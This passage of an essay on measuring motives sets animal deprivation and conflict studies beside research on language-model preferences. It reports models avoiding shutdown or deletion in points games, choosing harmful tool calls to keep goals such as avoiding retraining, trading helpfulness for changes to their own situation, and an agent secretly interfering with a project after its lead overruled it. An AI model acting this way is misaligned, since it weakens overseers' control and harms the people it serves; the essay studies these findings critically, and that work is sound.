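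Fifty runs of one prompt also provide less varied data than fifty rats would, because they are more like fifty tests of one animal in the same room. They give a good estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but no information about how it would respond to a paraphrase.

### Shutdown, deletion and free time

Pain is an odd penalty for a computer program. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 would bring reduced computing power, the loss of abilities such as web search, a shutdown, human oversight, or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 would bring free time. The researchers tested eight models at eleven levels of each outcome, again with 50 runs per level. At level 0, they named the outcome but told the model there would be none of it, to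 check whether the word "deletion" alone makes a model avoid 3.

This gave 48 combinations of a model and an outcome. Choices changed reliably with the level in 23, and 15 had an indifference point within the scale. Mikaelson and colleagues classed five combinations (10.4%) as showing coherent preferences. Their introduction gives 8.3%, which matches the four combinations with an abrupt switch and leaves out the one gradual case. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations (54.2%).

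The 54.2% includes cases in which a model may have had a preference. In 14 of those 26 combinations, the model's choices did not vary at any level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved this way with all six outcomes. Similarly, a rat that crossed an electrified floor at every voltage would have no indifference point in the range tested, but it would clearly have a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a better example of a model without structured preferences, because its choices varied with no clear relation to the level.

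The 10.4% figure is probably too low. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step. With 50 runs per level, chance can shift a percentage by about seven points, so a model with a smooth underlying trade-off could fail. When the threat was a loss of abilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched completely from one choice to the other, with a steep slope, but the researchers still classed its trade-off as weak because the pattern was unstable.

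Some of the switches they did accept show that two models responded differently to the same threat of deletion. The deletion scale gave the chance of deletion, with 10 meaning certainty. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the threat almost as a prohibition, taking the three points when there was no risk and giving them up at the lowest risk above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traded the risk off against the points and kept taking them until the risk reached about 50%.

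Avoiding shutdown might also serve the goal of scoring points, since a model that has been shut down can't play another round. The game would then involve one goal, not two. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment but told the models it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior hardly changed. GPT-5's response to losing abilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as partial support for the one-goal explanation. But its slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the repeat used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

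### Fourteen goals against eighteen harms

Both points games vary one side of the choice and leave the other fixed at a few points, but Jaipersaud and Creager varied both sides. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 goal conflicts. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Two of the goals, stopping retraining from changing the model's harmlessness and serving American interests, came from well-known safety experiments.

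In the simplest prompt, a few lines describe a conflict and the model must answer A or B. One letter stands for causing harm to keep the goal, and the other for refusing and losing the goal. The researchers calculated the logit margin by subtracting the score for refusal from the score for harm, so a positive margin means the model leans towards harm. They averaged the margin over five wordings, each with the options in both orders, so that any bias towards the letter A would cancel out.

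They also measured the goals and the harms separately. They asked the language model which of two losses was worse and, in other prompts, which of two harmful acts was more severe. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that uses paired comparisons to place each item on a numerical scale. The difference between two items' values translates into a probability, just as a logit margin does. If one loss has a value of 3 and another has a value of 1, the language model should call the first one worse 88% of the time. The fitted order agreed with the language model's choices for 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms. Both goals from the safety experiments fell near the middle of the goal scale.

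The main test was whether these two scales could predict the conflicts. The formula is

margin = α + β_G × G − β_H × H

where G is the importance of the goal and H is the severity of the harm, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The constants α, β_G and β_H come from fitting the formula to the conflict data.

Suppose α = 1, β_G = 3 and β_H = 4, which are invented values. If a goal is one standard deviation more important than average and a harm is half a standard deviation more severe, the margin is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and the model picks harm 88% of the time. If the severity rises to 1, the margin falls to 0, which is the indifference point. The ratio of β_H to β_G gives the exchange rate, so one standard deviation of severity cancels out 4/3 standard deviations of importance.

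The researchers fitted the formula to some conflicts and used it to predict others. The predictions accounted for 55.8% of the variation in margins (R² = 0.558), compared with 23.4% using only the goals and 30.2% using only the harms. The formula did almost as well when the researchers withheld every conflict involving a particular goal (R² = 0.544) or harm (R² = 0.557). Balasko and Cabanac tested their trade-off surface for rats in the same way.

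The formula assumes that a more important goal shifts the margin by the same amount whatever the harm. Dropping this assumption and adjusting for the type of harm raised R² only to 0.592. Ignoring the two scales and estimating a separate weight for each goal and each harm directly from the conflicts raised it to 0.810. So how bad the model rates a loss, compared with other losses, only partly determines how much harm it will accept to prevent that loss. If the model had a common currency, its ratings and choices should agree closely.

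All these results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The method works on any model whose token scores are available, but other models may have different exchange rates or may not add up goals and harms in this way.

### One conflict presented eight ways

Jaipersaud and Creager also varied how they presented the same conflicts. The first two presentations in this table used all 252 conflicts, and the last six all used the same 94.

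| How the model meets the conflict | How it responds | Rate of harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines of text | one letter | varies by conflict |
| A few lines of text | one letter, then a tool call | varies by conflict |
| A short fictional story | one letter | 37.5% |
| The same story | a sentence describing its next action | 47.8% |
| The same story | a tool call | 73.8% |
| A mailbox with the relevant messages open and the harmful option spelled out | several tool calls | 45.3% |
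| The same mailbox, but the model must work out what would save the goal | several tool calls | 25.4% |
| The same mailbox, but the model must also find the messages | several tool calls | 2.8% |

The rate of harmful actions ranges from under 3% to almost 74% although the goals and harms are the same throughout. To explain such differences, the researchers split the rate into two parts:

harmful-action rate = rate of reaching any resolution × share of resolutions that are harmful

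A response resolves the conflict if the model either chooses the harmful act or refuses. Out of 1,000 tool-call responses to the stories, about 869 would resolve the conflict, and 738 of those (84.9%) would be harmful. Out of 1,000 responses in which the model described its next action in a sentence, about 917 would resolve the conflict, but only 478 of those (52.1%) would be harmful. Asking for a tool call therefore raised the share of resolutions that were harmful without making the model resolve the conflict more often.

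In the mailbox that the model had to search, 16% of runs reached a resolution and 2.8% of all runs ended in a harmful one, so roughly one resolution in six was harmful. An agent that resolved every conflict and did harm in 2.8% of them would have the same overall rate of harm but be far safer. We can't assume that the unresolved runs would have split in the same proportion, because the conflicts the agent uncovered may have been unusual.

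Adding a story also moved the logit margin. The fitted relation was

margin with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without story

A conflict with a margin of 5 in the short version leads to a harmful answer more than 99% of the time. The formula gives the same conflict a margin of about −2 in the story version, or a 12% chance of a harmful answer. The order of the conflicts changed much less than their absolute margins, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions (1 would mean the same order). A researcher could use the short prompts to guess which conflicts are riskiest, but not to estimate how often an agent would do harm or how severe a harm has to be before it refuses.

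In the version with a letter followed by a tool call, the researchers sometimes inserted the letter themselves to see what the model would do after a choice it rarely makes. The model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. These figures may overstate the link between choice and action, because the model could see the letter in its transcript and only had to continue consistently. When it went straight from a story to a tool call, it did harm about twice as often as its one-letter answers suggested.

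### Changes to a model's own situation

Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models would give up some helpfulness or harmlessness in exchange for changes to their own circumstances, which it calls welfare interventions. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first interviewed the model and collected changes that the model suggested, such as being able to end conversations. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model's preference for these changes, which it had not directly trained, could override the model's trained goals of being helpful and harmless.

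Each question asked which of two situations the model preferred. In one, Anthropic makes the change. In the other, Claude helps someone or refuses a harmful request, with minor, moderate or high stakes. Mythos Preview chose the change over minor help, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 45% of the time. Mythos Preview chose the change over preventing a minor harm, such as an insulting message, only 12% of the time, and the rates for all the models tested were between 8% and 20%.

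Anthropic also asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and order, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's majority answer. This flip rate was 8% for Mythos Preview and under 24% for every model, so the answers were not close to random.

It does not rule out an effect of framing. The 83% comes from prompts that began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". Without that sentence, the rate was 59%, so adding it raised the odds from about 1.4 to 4.9. A note saying that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare raised the rate further, apparently to 91%. The system card is inconsistent, and one passage probably swaps the two figures, giving 91% for the welfare-team prompt and 83% for the note. Across the same three conditions, the rate rose from 47% to 80% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 40% to 45% to 57% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the pattern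 as the same for all three models.

So a low flip rate and a large framing effect can occur together. The model answered consistently within each framing, but the framing determined its answers. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Similarly, when Jaipersaud and Creager added a story, the order changed less than the level.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses a finer scale. The mildest harm is "a brief flicker of annoyance they'd forget within the hour", and the worst is a cyberattack that seriously harms thousands of people. Each trade applies either to one conversation or to all Claude models and users. Mythos 5.1 almost never accepted more than the mildest harm in return for a change to its situation. If the model has an indifference point for harm, that point must be near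 the bottom of the scale.

It was more willing to give up helpfulness, choosing the change in 25% of those trades. The other models tested ranged from 14% to 41%. Anthropic had earlier found Claude Sonnet 5 more willing than previous models to make this kind of trade. The 25% is not comparable with the 83% for Mythos Preview, because it averages over help of every size and comes from different scenarios.

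The model's reasoning for these choices revealed a flaw in the design. In 71% of the responses where Mythos 5.1 chose the change over helping, it argued that the change would also benefit users. A change that serves both goals creates little conflict between them, as Lorenz's jewel fish illustrated. When Anthropic removed every response with this kind of reasoning, the rate at which the model chose the change fell from 25% to 13%. That correction depends on the written reasoning showing what led to the choice, and it may not. A better test would use changes that could not plausibly help any user.

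### Fitted utilities and exchange rates

Researchers can also build a scale without gradually making an option less attractive. They ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then find the numbers, called utilities, that best fit its choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using a statistical model devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In Thurstone's model, the value of an outcome varies a little from one comparison to the next, along a bell curve, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The farther apart the average values of two outcomes are, the more consistently the chooser picks the one with the higher average.

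Utilities fitted to a model's choices directly give exchange rates between outcomes. If saving ten people in one country has the same utility as saving one person in another, the rate is ten to one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) notes that earlier studies of this kind found coherent rankings that developers had not intended, including some that valued people of certain nationalities above others. If those rankings are goals, they are a serious safety problem.

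Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved among different religions, nationalities or animal species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The choices were therefore highly consistent, at least in that format.

Next they tested whether the preferred outcomes would motivate better work. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese. They told the model that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models then compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with which piece.

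The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 model-task pairs showed a reliable improvement.

A result like this means little without a positive control, because the judges might have been unable to recognise better work or the models might already have been doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman ran several such checks, which showed that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. When they urged the model to perform well, the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

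A ranking that appears only when a model has to pick A or B is too narrow to count as a goal. The experiment calls for some caution, though, because winning a competition so that a fictional sponsor will fund something is a remote reward, and plenty of people would not write a better essay for it either. Still, stated consequences did have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from prompts that named no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that safety training had probably covered, so this drop may be a milder form of refusal rather than a response to low utility.

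A preference could also show in places other than the quality of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The format of the question also matters. Jaipersaud and Creager cite a study by Andy Liu and colleagues (2026) in which models' priorities shifted when the researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. An exchange rate taken from forced choices does describe how the model behaves in forced choices, but researchers have to test separately whether it applies anywhere else.

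### Stated and paid prices

A rat that pushes open a 200-gram door has done the work, however it understood the door, and Warden's rats had felt the shock before their test began. The models in the points games received no pain and got nothing in exchange for their points. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to deliver the shutdowns or free time that their prompts described.

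This makes both possible results hard to interpret. If a threat of deletion doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may have little motivation to avoid deletion, or it may have treated the threat as part of a game. If the threat does change its behaviour, the model may only be following a pattern in human writing, where characters avoid pain and death. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour, but leave open whether those feelings, or anything like them, motivate the models.

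Using a harm that is only described in text is less of a problem when the harm would fall on someone other than the model. An agent working in a company also learns about harm by reading. If it cancels an ambulance, it will have seen only a message saying that a person needs one. The prompts that Jaipersaud and Creager used therefore contain much the same evidence that an agent would have in real use, apart from any signs that the mailbox is simulated. This is not true of a prompt in which the model is told it will feel pain of 7 out of 10.

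Sometimes an answer can serve one goal only by serving another less well. Sonia Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied language models using a theory that Erica Yoon and colleagues had developed to explain polite speech in people. The theory treats a polite remark as a compromise between competing social goals. Suppose a friend asks about a poem that you thought was terrible. "It was terrible" is informative but unkind, "it was amazing" is kind but false, and "it wasn't amazing" serves both goals a little. The kinder remark really does tell the friend less. By fitting the theory to a model's choices of what to say, researchers can estimate how much weight each goal has. However, they choose the list of goals in advance, so the estimated weights will be misleading if something else shaped the remarks.

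Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment was also only partly real. The writing was real work that the judges could compare, but the reward was only promised.

To weigh a model's goals this way, a researcher would have to make pursuing one goal use up something that the model's outputs otherwise tend to secure, which for an agent could be turns. Suppose an agent has 40 turns to handle ten customer requests, and each request takes three turns. Each request also involves private records, and asking permission to open them takes extra turns. If asking takes one turn, the agent can still finish all ten requests. If it takes two, the agent can finish only eight, and if it takes five, only five. The researcher increases the number of turns that asking takes until the agent skips asking and opens the records half the time. At that indifference point, the number of requests that asking would leave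 unfinished would measure the strength of the agent's goal of protecting privacy.

The experiment would need a version in which asking uses no turns, to confirm that the agent asks when it has no reason not to. It would also need a check that the agent keeps track of its turns. An agent that never notices the limit will keep asking no matter how many turns it uses, which would look like an extremely strong commitment to privacy. It would help to show the number of turns left on every screen, then repeat the runs without the display. If the indifference point is much lower with the display, the agent had not been fully accounting for the turns it used without it.

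## What does depriving an animal reveal about its motives?

A mouse that has stopped at the edge of an open arena with food in the middle may be both very hungry and very frightened, or it may just be resting. Researchers can't tell these apart by titration, but they can withhold food from the mouse for a day and then put it back in the same arena. If it now heads for the food, hunger can affect what it does there.

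That still doesn't show that the mouse was already hungry, because the fast may have created the drive. To find out, the researcher has to let the mouse eat its fill before the test. If hunger had kept the mouse at the edge, it should go back to its corner. If it was only resting there, it should stay. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* treats satiation as a third operation behind the idea of a drive, after deprivation and measurement, and notes that researchers carry it out in very different ways. This makes experiments harder to compare, since 24 hours without food has less effect on a rat that started full than on one that started half-fed.

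If a fast doesn't change an animal's choices, hunger may be irrelevant, but the fast may also have been too short, or the other drive too strong for any amount of hunger to overcome. The researcher should therefore check that fasted animals eat more when food is freely available. The test should also be run near the indifference point, where a small effect is easiest to see. The rat in the earlier example is indifferent when the door to the rich food weighs 150 grams. A fast that raises its log-odds of choosing the rich food by 1 would increase that choice from 50% to 73% at that weight, but only from 95% to 98% with no weight on the door.

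### Hunger and the presence of food

A rat may go to a food tray because it is hungry or because the food smells unusually good. Hunger is an internal state, while the food and its smell are incentives, which are things outside the animal that attract it. Researchers can separate the effects of the two with a factorial design, in which they test rats at every level of hunger both with and without the incentive.

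Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, tested male mice that had eaten freely or fasted for 18 or 48 hours. They put a sexually receptive female in each male's cage for 20 minutes, with or without food, and scored his behavior second by second. Hungrier males spent less time mating when food was present, but without food the males spent about the same amount of time mating however long they had fasted.

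The second result rules out the possibility, left open by the first, that two days without food had made the males too weak to mate. Food didn't simply distract the males either, since it made a clear difference to mating only in the hungriest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fed male mates for six minutes with or without food in the cage, while a male that has fasted for 48 hours mates for two minutes with food and six without. Fasting then reduces mating by four minutes when there is food and not at all when there isn't. Weakness would have reduced it by roughly the same amount in both cases.

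Males also ate less when a female was present, at every level of hunger, and ate more than usual after she was gone. So her presence had delayed their eating without removing their hunger, and each drive could hold back the other.

The psychologist Judson Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), describes a similar design with people. Leo Postman and Richard Crutchfield asked volunteers who had gone up to six hours without food to fill in the missing letters of words, only some of which were likely to become food words. Hunger alone had no simple effect on how many food words they produced, but they produced more when the list began with food words, particularly on later items that were moderately likely to become food words. An item that everyone or nobody completes as "bread" doesn't help detect differences in hunger. Six hours is a mild fast, so the experiment is weak evidence that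 hunger has no effect on such words.

### Where a hungry, frightened rat stops

The American psychologist Neal Miller used hunger and fear to predict where an animal would stop. He trained hungry rats to run down an alley to food, then shocked them at the food. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, the rats afterwards ran only part of the way, and stopped farther from the food if the shock had been stronger.

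Miller explained this with two gradients. Let x be the rat's distance from the food. The tendency to approach and the tendency to avoid both weaken with distance:

approach = a₀ − kₐ·x

avoidance = v₀ − kᵥ·x

Here a₀ and v₀ are the strengths of the two tendencies at the food itself, and kₐ and kᵥ are the amounts they lose with each centimetre of distance. Miller assumed that avoidance falls off faster, so kᵥ is larger than kₐ. Far from the food, approach is stronger and the rat moves forward. Close to the food, avoidance is stronger and the rat backs away. It stops where the two are equal, and solving for x gives

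x = (v₀ − a₀)/(kᵥ − kₐ)

Suppose we measure both tendencies in grams of pull, and that v₀ = 180, kᵥ = 1.0 and kₐ = 0.2. These numbers are invented. If the rat gets hungrier, a₀ rises and the whole approach line moves up:

| Approach at the food (a₀) | Stopping distance | Strength of each tendency at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 150 cm | 30 g |
| 100 g | 100 cm | 80 g |
| 140 g | 50 cm | 130 g |
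| 180 g | 0 cm (the rat reaches the food) | 180 g |

Each extra gram of approach strength brings the rat 1.25 centimetres closer to the food. The last column shows that a hungrier rat also stops where both tendencies are stronger, so the conflict is much more severe for the rat that stops at 50 centimetres than for the one that stops at 150. A stronger shock would raise v₀ and move the stopping point farther from the food.

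If approach had the steeper gradient, a rat slightly nearer the food than the crossing point would run to the food and a rat slightly farther away would flee, so neither would settle there. Miller expected avoidance to be steeper because approach depends more on hunger, an internal state that stays with the rat along the alley, while avoidance depends more on external cues, the sights and smells of the place where it got the shock.

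Brown tested the assumption in 1948 by putting rats in a harness attached to a spring, which recorded how hard they pulled. One group had learned to run down an alley to food and had then gone about two days without eating. Another group had received a strong shock at the end of the alley, and never any food. The hungry rats pulled towards the food with about 57 grams of force when Brown stopped them 30 centimetres away, and with about 41 grams at 170 centimetres. The frightened rats pulled away from the shock with about 198 grams at the nearer point and only 2 at the farther one, so avoidance weakened more steeply with distance than approach did. Rats that had gone without food for only an hour pulled less hard towards it, as the model requires.

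Straight lines through Brown's averages cross at about 140 centimetres, which is where a rat with both experiences should stop. That figure is rough because no rat in these groups had both experiences, and Brown measured each group at only two distances, too few to tell a line from a curve. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict* reports a check on the shape in which sixteen rats ran down a 20-foot runway for sugar solution. Their speed over successive stretches followed a curve as well as a straight line, though some of the curve may reflect the time a rat takes to get up to speed. Whether the lines are straight or curved, a hungrier rat will stop closer to the food, as Miller predicted, as long as hunger raises the approach curve and avoidance is steeper where the two cross.

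### Feeding under a predator

Miller's rats had to learn where the danger was, but wild animals face a similar choice between food and safety at most meals. In *Influence of a predator on the optimal foraging behaviour of sticklebacks*, Milinski and Heller (1978) gave hungry sticklebacks a swarm of water fleas that was denser in some places than others. Undisturbed fish mostly attacked the densest part. After the researchers moved a model kingfisher over the tank, the fish preferred less dense parts.

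The likely reason is that a fish in a dense swarm eats faster but has to concentrate harder to pick out one flea, so it is less likely to notice a predator. The frightened fish kept feeding but gave up some food for safety, much as the frightened rat stops part way down the alley. But the kingfisher changed the fish's fear rather than its hunger, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much difference hunger makes.

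Giles (1987), in *Predation risk and reduced foraging activity in fish*, varied both hunger and fear by testing sticklebacks after different periods without food, some undisturbed and some recently frightened. Fish with parasites foraged more actively, recovered faster after a fright and responded sooner to deprivation. Hunger may not fully explain these differences. The parasite lives on its host's resources, as if depriving it of food, but a tapeworm common in sticklebacks can only mature inside a bird that has eaten the fish, so the parasite might also benefit from making its host bolder in ways unrelated to hunger. Withholding food from uninfected fish is therefore a cleaner test of hunger's effect.

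### Hunger against fear, company and thirst

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) found that hunger in mice could suppress thirst, anxiety, fear of predators and interest in other mice, often only when the mouse could get at food. Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) describes the separate tests. Hungry mice spent more time in the exposed centre of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, if there was food there. Fed mice kept to the corners or the unscented chamber. Mice that had lived alone strongly preferred another mouse's company to food when they were full, but hunger shifted their preference towards the food.

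According to Medical Xpress, the results suggest that hunger may be at the top of a hierarchy of motives. They don't establish a ranking, for the same reason Warden's counts of crossings didn't. The researchers used one kind of fox scent and one length of isolation, and a live fox might have changed the order. In the thirst test, mice that were hungry and thirsty ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. This shows that hunger competes with thirst, but not that it would outweigh thirst however hungry or thirsty the mice were.

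Later, *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) measured this competition choice by choice. The researchers restricted mice's food and water, then held each mouse's head in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. One smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked first. Another smell signalled that neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session, until they had had enough food and water.

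The mice chose food or water many times in a row, then suddenly switched to the other. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these runs matched a process with a fixed chance of switching at each choice, about 6%, which makes the average run about 16 choices long. This pattern doesn't fit two simpler explanations. If hunger outranked thirst, the mice should have eaten until they were full and then started drinking. If they always served the greater need, they should have evened the two out and then alternated regularly.

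The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more likely it was to choose water, although its previous choice was a better predictor. The link between need and choice is partly automatic, because the researchers measured thirst and hunger by how much water and food the mouse went on to take before it stopped.

This pattern complicates titration. A mouse that chooses water half the time over a whole session can still be strongly committed to one option at almost any moment, so an experimenter who watched only a few choices would think it had a clear preference. Long series are also less informative than they look. If each choice repeats the last one 90% of the time, 100 consecutive choices measure the mouse's average preference about as precisely as 11 independent choices.

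Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time. In the second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know what was coming, activity in about a fifth of the neurons was related to its next choice. To explain this, the researchers compared the state of the brain to a ball on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow, thirst deepens the water hollow, and random activity moves the ball around until it crosses from one to the other. As this model predicts, mice were more likely to switch after a longer wait, even though their needs had not changed. The match was moderate (R² = 0.41). In this model, a need changes the odds of being in each hollow, so a single choice for food is poor evidence that hunger is the stronger drive.

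### What else changes during a fast

Withholding food does more than make an animal hungry. Burnett and colleagues found that mice lost fat and muscle within 18 hours and more of both within 48, while their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rose. The test without food addressed whether weakness explained the males' behavior. In females, a 48-hour fast reduced receptiveness to males, but switching on their hunger neurons while they were well fed did not. Something about the long fast other than hunger, such as weight loss or stress, probably put them off mating.

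Another possibility is that deprivation raises general arousal. Clark Hull held that any deprivation raises a single overall level of drive, which multiplies every tendency the animal has. Brown, who in 1961 thought this was probably the most useful theory of motivation available, explains that it predicts better performance when the correct response is already the strongest and worse performance when a wrong one is. But multiplying every quantity in Miller's formula by the same amount, such as doubling a₀, v₀, kₐ and kᵥ, doesn't change the stopping point, because the multiplier cancels. So if a fasted rat stops closer to the food, the fast must have changed approach relative to avoidance, not just raised general arousal.

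A direct check is to compare the effects of a second kind of deprivation. In *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, Beck and Ellis measured the weakest sugar solution that rats would press a bar for in preference to the alternative. Hungry rats responded to weaker solutions than rats that had eaten, but thirsty rats didn't prefer sugar at all. If hunger had only made the rats restless or uncomfortable, thirst should have had a similar effect.

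Pain experiments can also test whether the effect is specific. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes work on hungry mice by Nicholas Betley's team at the University of Pennsylvania. The mice spent less time than controls licking an inflamed paw, but reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. Hunger had not simply dulled their senses or made them sluggish, because either should have weakened both reactions.

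The most awkward side effect of fasting is that it also changes the opposing drive, when it is meant to change hunger and leave fear alone. The abstract of *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that, in standard tests that use open and exposed spaces, mice were markedly less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12 hours or none. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* argues that animals need both a stronger drive to eat and weaker fear and anxiety to find food in dangerous places.

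The stopping point can't separate these effects, since it depends on the difference between v₀ and a₀. In the invented example, raising a₀ from 60 to 100 grams moves the rat from 150 centimetres to 100, and so does lowering v₀ from 180 to 140. Brown's harness could separate them, because if fasting reduces fear, rats that have been shocked but never fed in the alley should pull less hard after fasting. Researchers also need to control for the time of day, because even fed mice were less anxious late in the light period than early in it. If two groups start fasting together and are tested after 12 and 24 hours, they will be at different points in their daily cycle. Staggering the starts lets the researcher test both groups at the same hour.

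### Three measures of thirst

Even if a fast changed only hunger, researchers would have to decide how to measure the change. Miller came to distrust any single measure. In the 1950s he measured thirst in rats by how much water they drank, how fast they pressed a lever that only occasionally provided water, and how much quinine, which is very bitter, he had to add to the water before they refused it. When he made rats thirsty by putting salt solution into their stomachs, the three measures changed differently over the next few hours.

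Measures of thirst can disagree because each also depends on something else. A rat's stomach size limits how much it can drink, so the amount drunk may level off while the rat would still work harder for water or put up with a worse taste. Lever pressing also depends on training and energy, and how much quinine a rat will accept in its water also depends on its sense of taste.

Measures of hunger can even move in opposite directions. In 1950, Miller, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson damaged a small area of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, in rats. The rats ate until they were obese, so they were hungrier than normal if hunger is measured by the amount eaten. But they were less hungry by two other measures, because they worked less hard for food and stopped eating it when a smaller amount of quinine was added.

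Effort can also increase when a drive hasn't changed. Brown describes an experiment by Frank Marzocco in which rats pressed a lever for food. The first time a press brought nothing, the average force of the next press rose from 28 to about 36 grams. The rats can't have become much hungrier between two presses. Brown says frustration may have caused the increase, but notes that the rats may instead have learned from experience that pushing harder often works.

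The British ethologist Robert Hinde used such disagreements to argue against "unitary" drives, meaning single quantities that control everything an animal does towards some end. He made the argument in a series of papers that included *Unitary Drives* (1959), and Beer sets it out in *Ethology* (1964). Researchers can measure one kind of behaviour by how often it happens, how intense it is, how quickly it starts, how long it lasts, and how strong a stimulus is needed to start or stop it. Hinde found that these measures were often far from perfectly correlated, which counts against a single quantity behind them all.

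Hinde also objected that researchers used "drive" to explain too many things at once. The same drive was supposed to provide the energy for an act, select the act, aim it, keep it going and end it. His studies of chaffinches showed that a single drive could obscure several separate processes. Chaffinches gather round an owl and call at it, but they respond less as the owl keeps appearing. To explain the details of this decline, Hinde needed separate effects that wore off over seconds, minutes and weeks. Some strengthened the response and others weakened it, and only some were specific to the stimulus.

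Beer adds evidence from gulls. Other researchers had treated several measures as interchangeable signs of a bird's tendency to incubate, including how close to the nest it landed after an alarm, how readily it left when its mate came to take over, and how long it had gone without sitting. Beer found that one measure could contradict the others. He also noticed circular reasoning in a study of terns, where the researchers used a tendency to approach the nest as shorthand for how likely a bird was to approach, then used that tendency to explain why it approached.

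Beer uses Ohm's law to illustrate an intervening variable, a quantity that helps predict one measurement from another. The voltage across a wire divided by the current through it is constant, and we call that constant the wire's resistance. To explain why the ratio is constant, a physicist has to add a claim about obstructed electrons, which other experiments can test. Drives are harder to justify than resistance because the corresponding ratios often aren't constant. But the example suggests that drives may still be useful within limits, since physicists use resistance even though the ratio changes when a wire heats up.

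Hinde's evidence refutes the idea that a single store of energy drives all the behaviour that serves one end. The concept of a drive is still useful when different measures agree, and agreement is most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses. If a longer fast makes a rat eat more, press a lever faster and tolerate more quinine, the size of its stomach can't explain the faster pressing, and how energetic it is can't explain its tolerance of quinine. Hunger is then the simplest explanation of all three changes. It isn't the simplest explanation for Miller's brain-damaged rats, so the researcher has to report how much they ate and how hard they worked as separate results.

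## Is putting a language model under pressure like depriving an animal?

A day without food changes a rat before its test begins. A language model doesn't eat, but researchers can withhold other things from it, including progress on a task, time, tokens, working tools, a person's approval and continued operation. They call this putting the model under pressure, and they usually do it in a setting where the model could solve the problem by breaking a rule.

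Researchers can either tell the model about a shortage or create one during the session, the single run of text in which the model works.

| Thing withheld | Telling the model | Making it happen in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | A message reports that earlier attempts failed | The agent's own attempts fail |
| Time | A manager writes that the deadline is tonight | A clock on the screen runs down |
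| Token budget | The prompt announces a limit | The software cuts the model off at the limit |
| Working tools | A notice reports an outage | The agent's calls return errors |
| Approval | Old messages record a manager's refusal | A manager refuses what the agent has just requested |
| Continued operation | An email announces a replacement | The session ends, and so does the experiment |

Creating a real shortage is closer to depriving an animal than describing one is, because an agent whose search tool fails still lacks the information afterwards. Researchers can't do the same with continued operation, because a model that has been switched off produces no more behaviour to study. They can only describe a shutdown to the model, just as pain is only described in the points games.

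It is easy to confuse telling a model that it has been deprived of something with actually depriving it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose project lead has overruled its objections and restricted its right to post messages. All of this supposedly happened before the session, and the agent learns about it from old messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. There was no version in which the lead had listened, so we can't tell how much the lead's refusals contributed to the interference.

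### Threats and goals, separately and together

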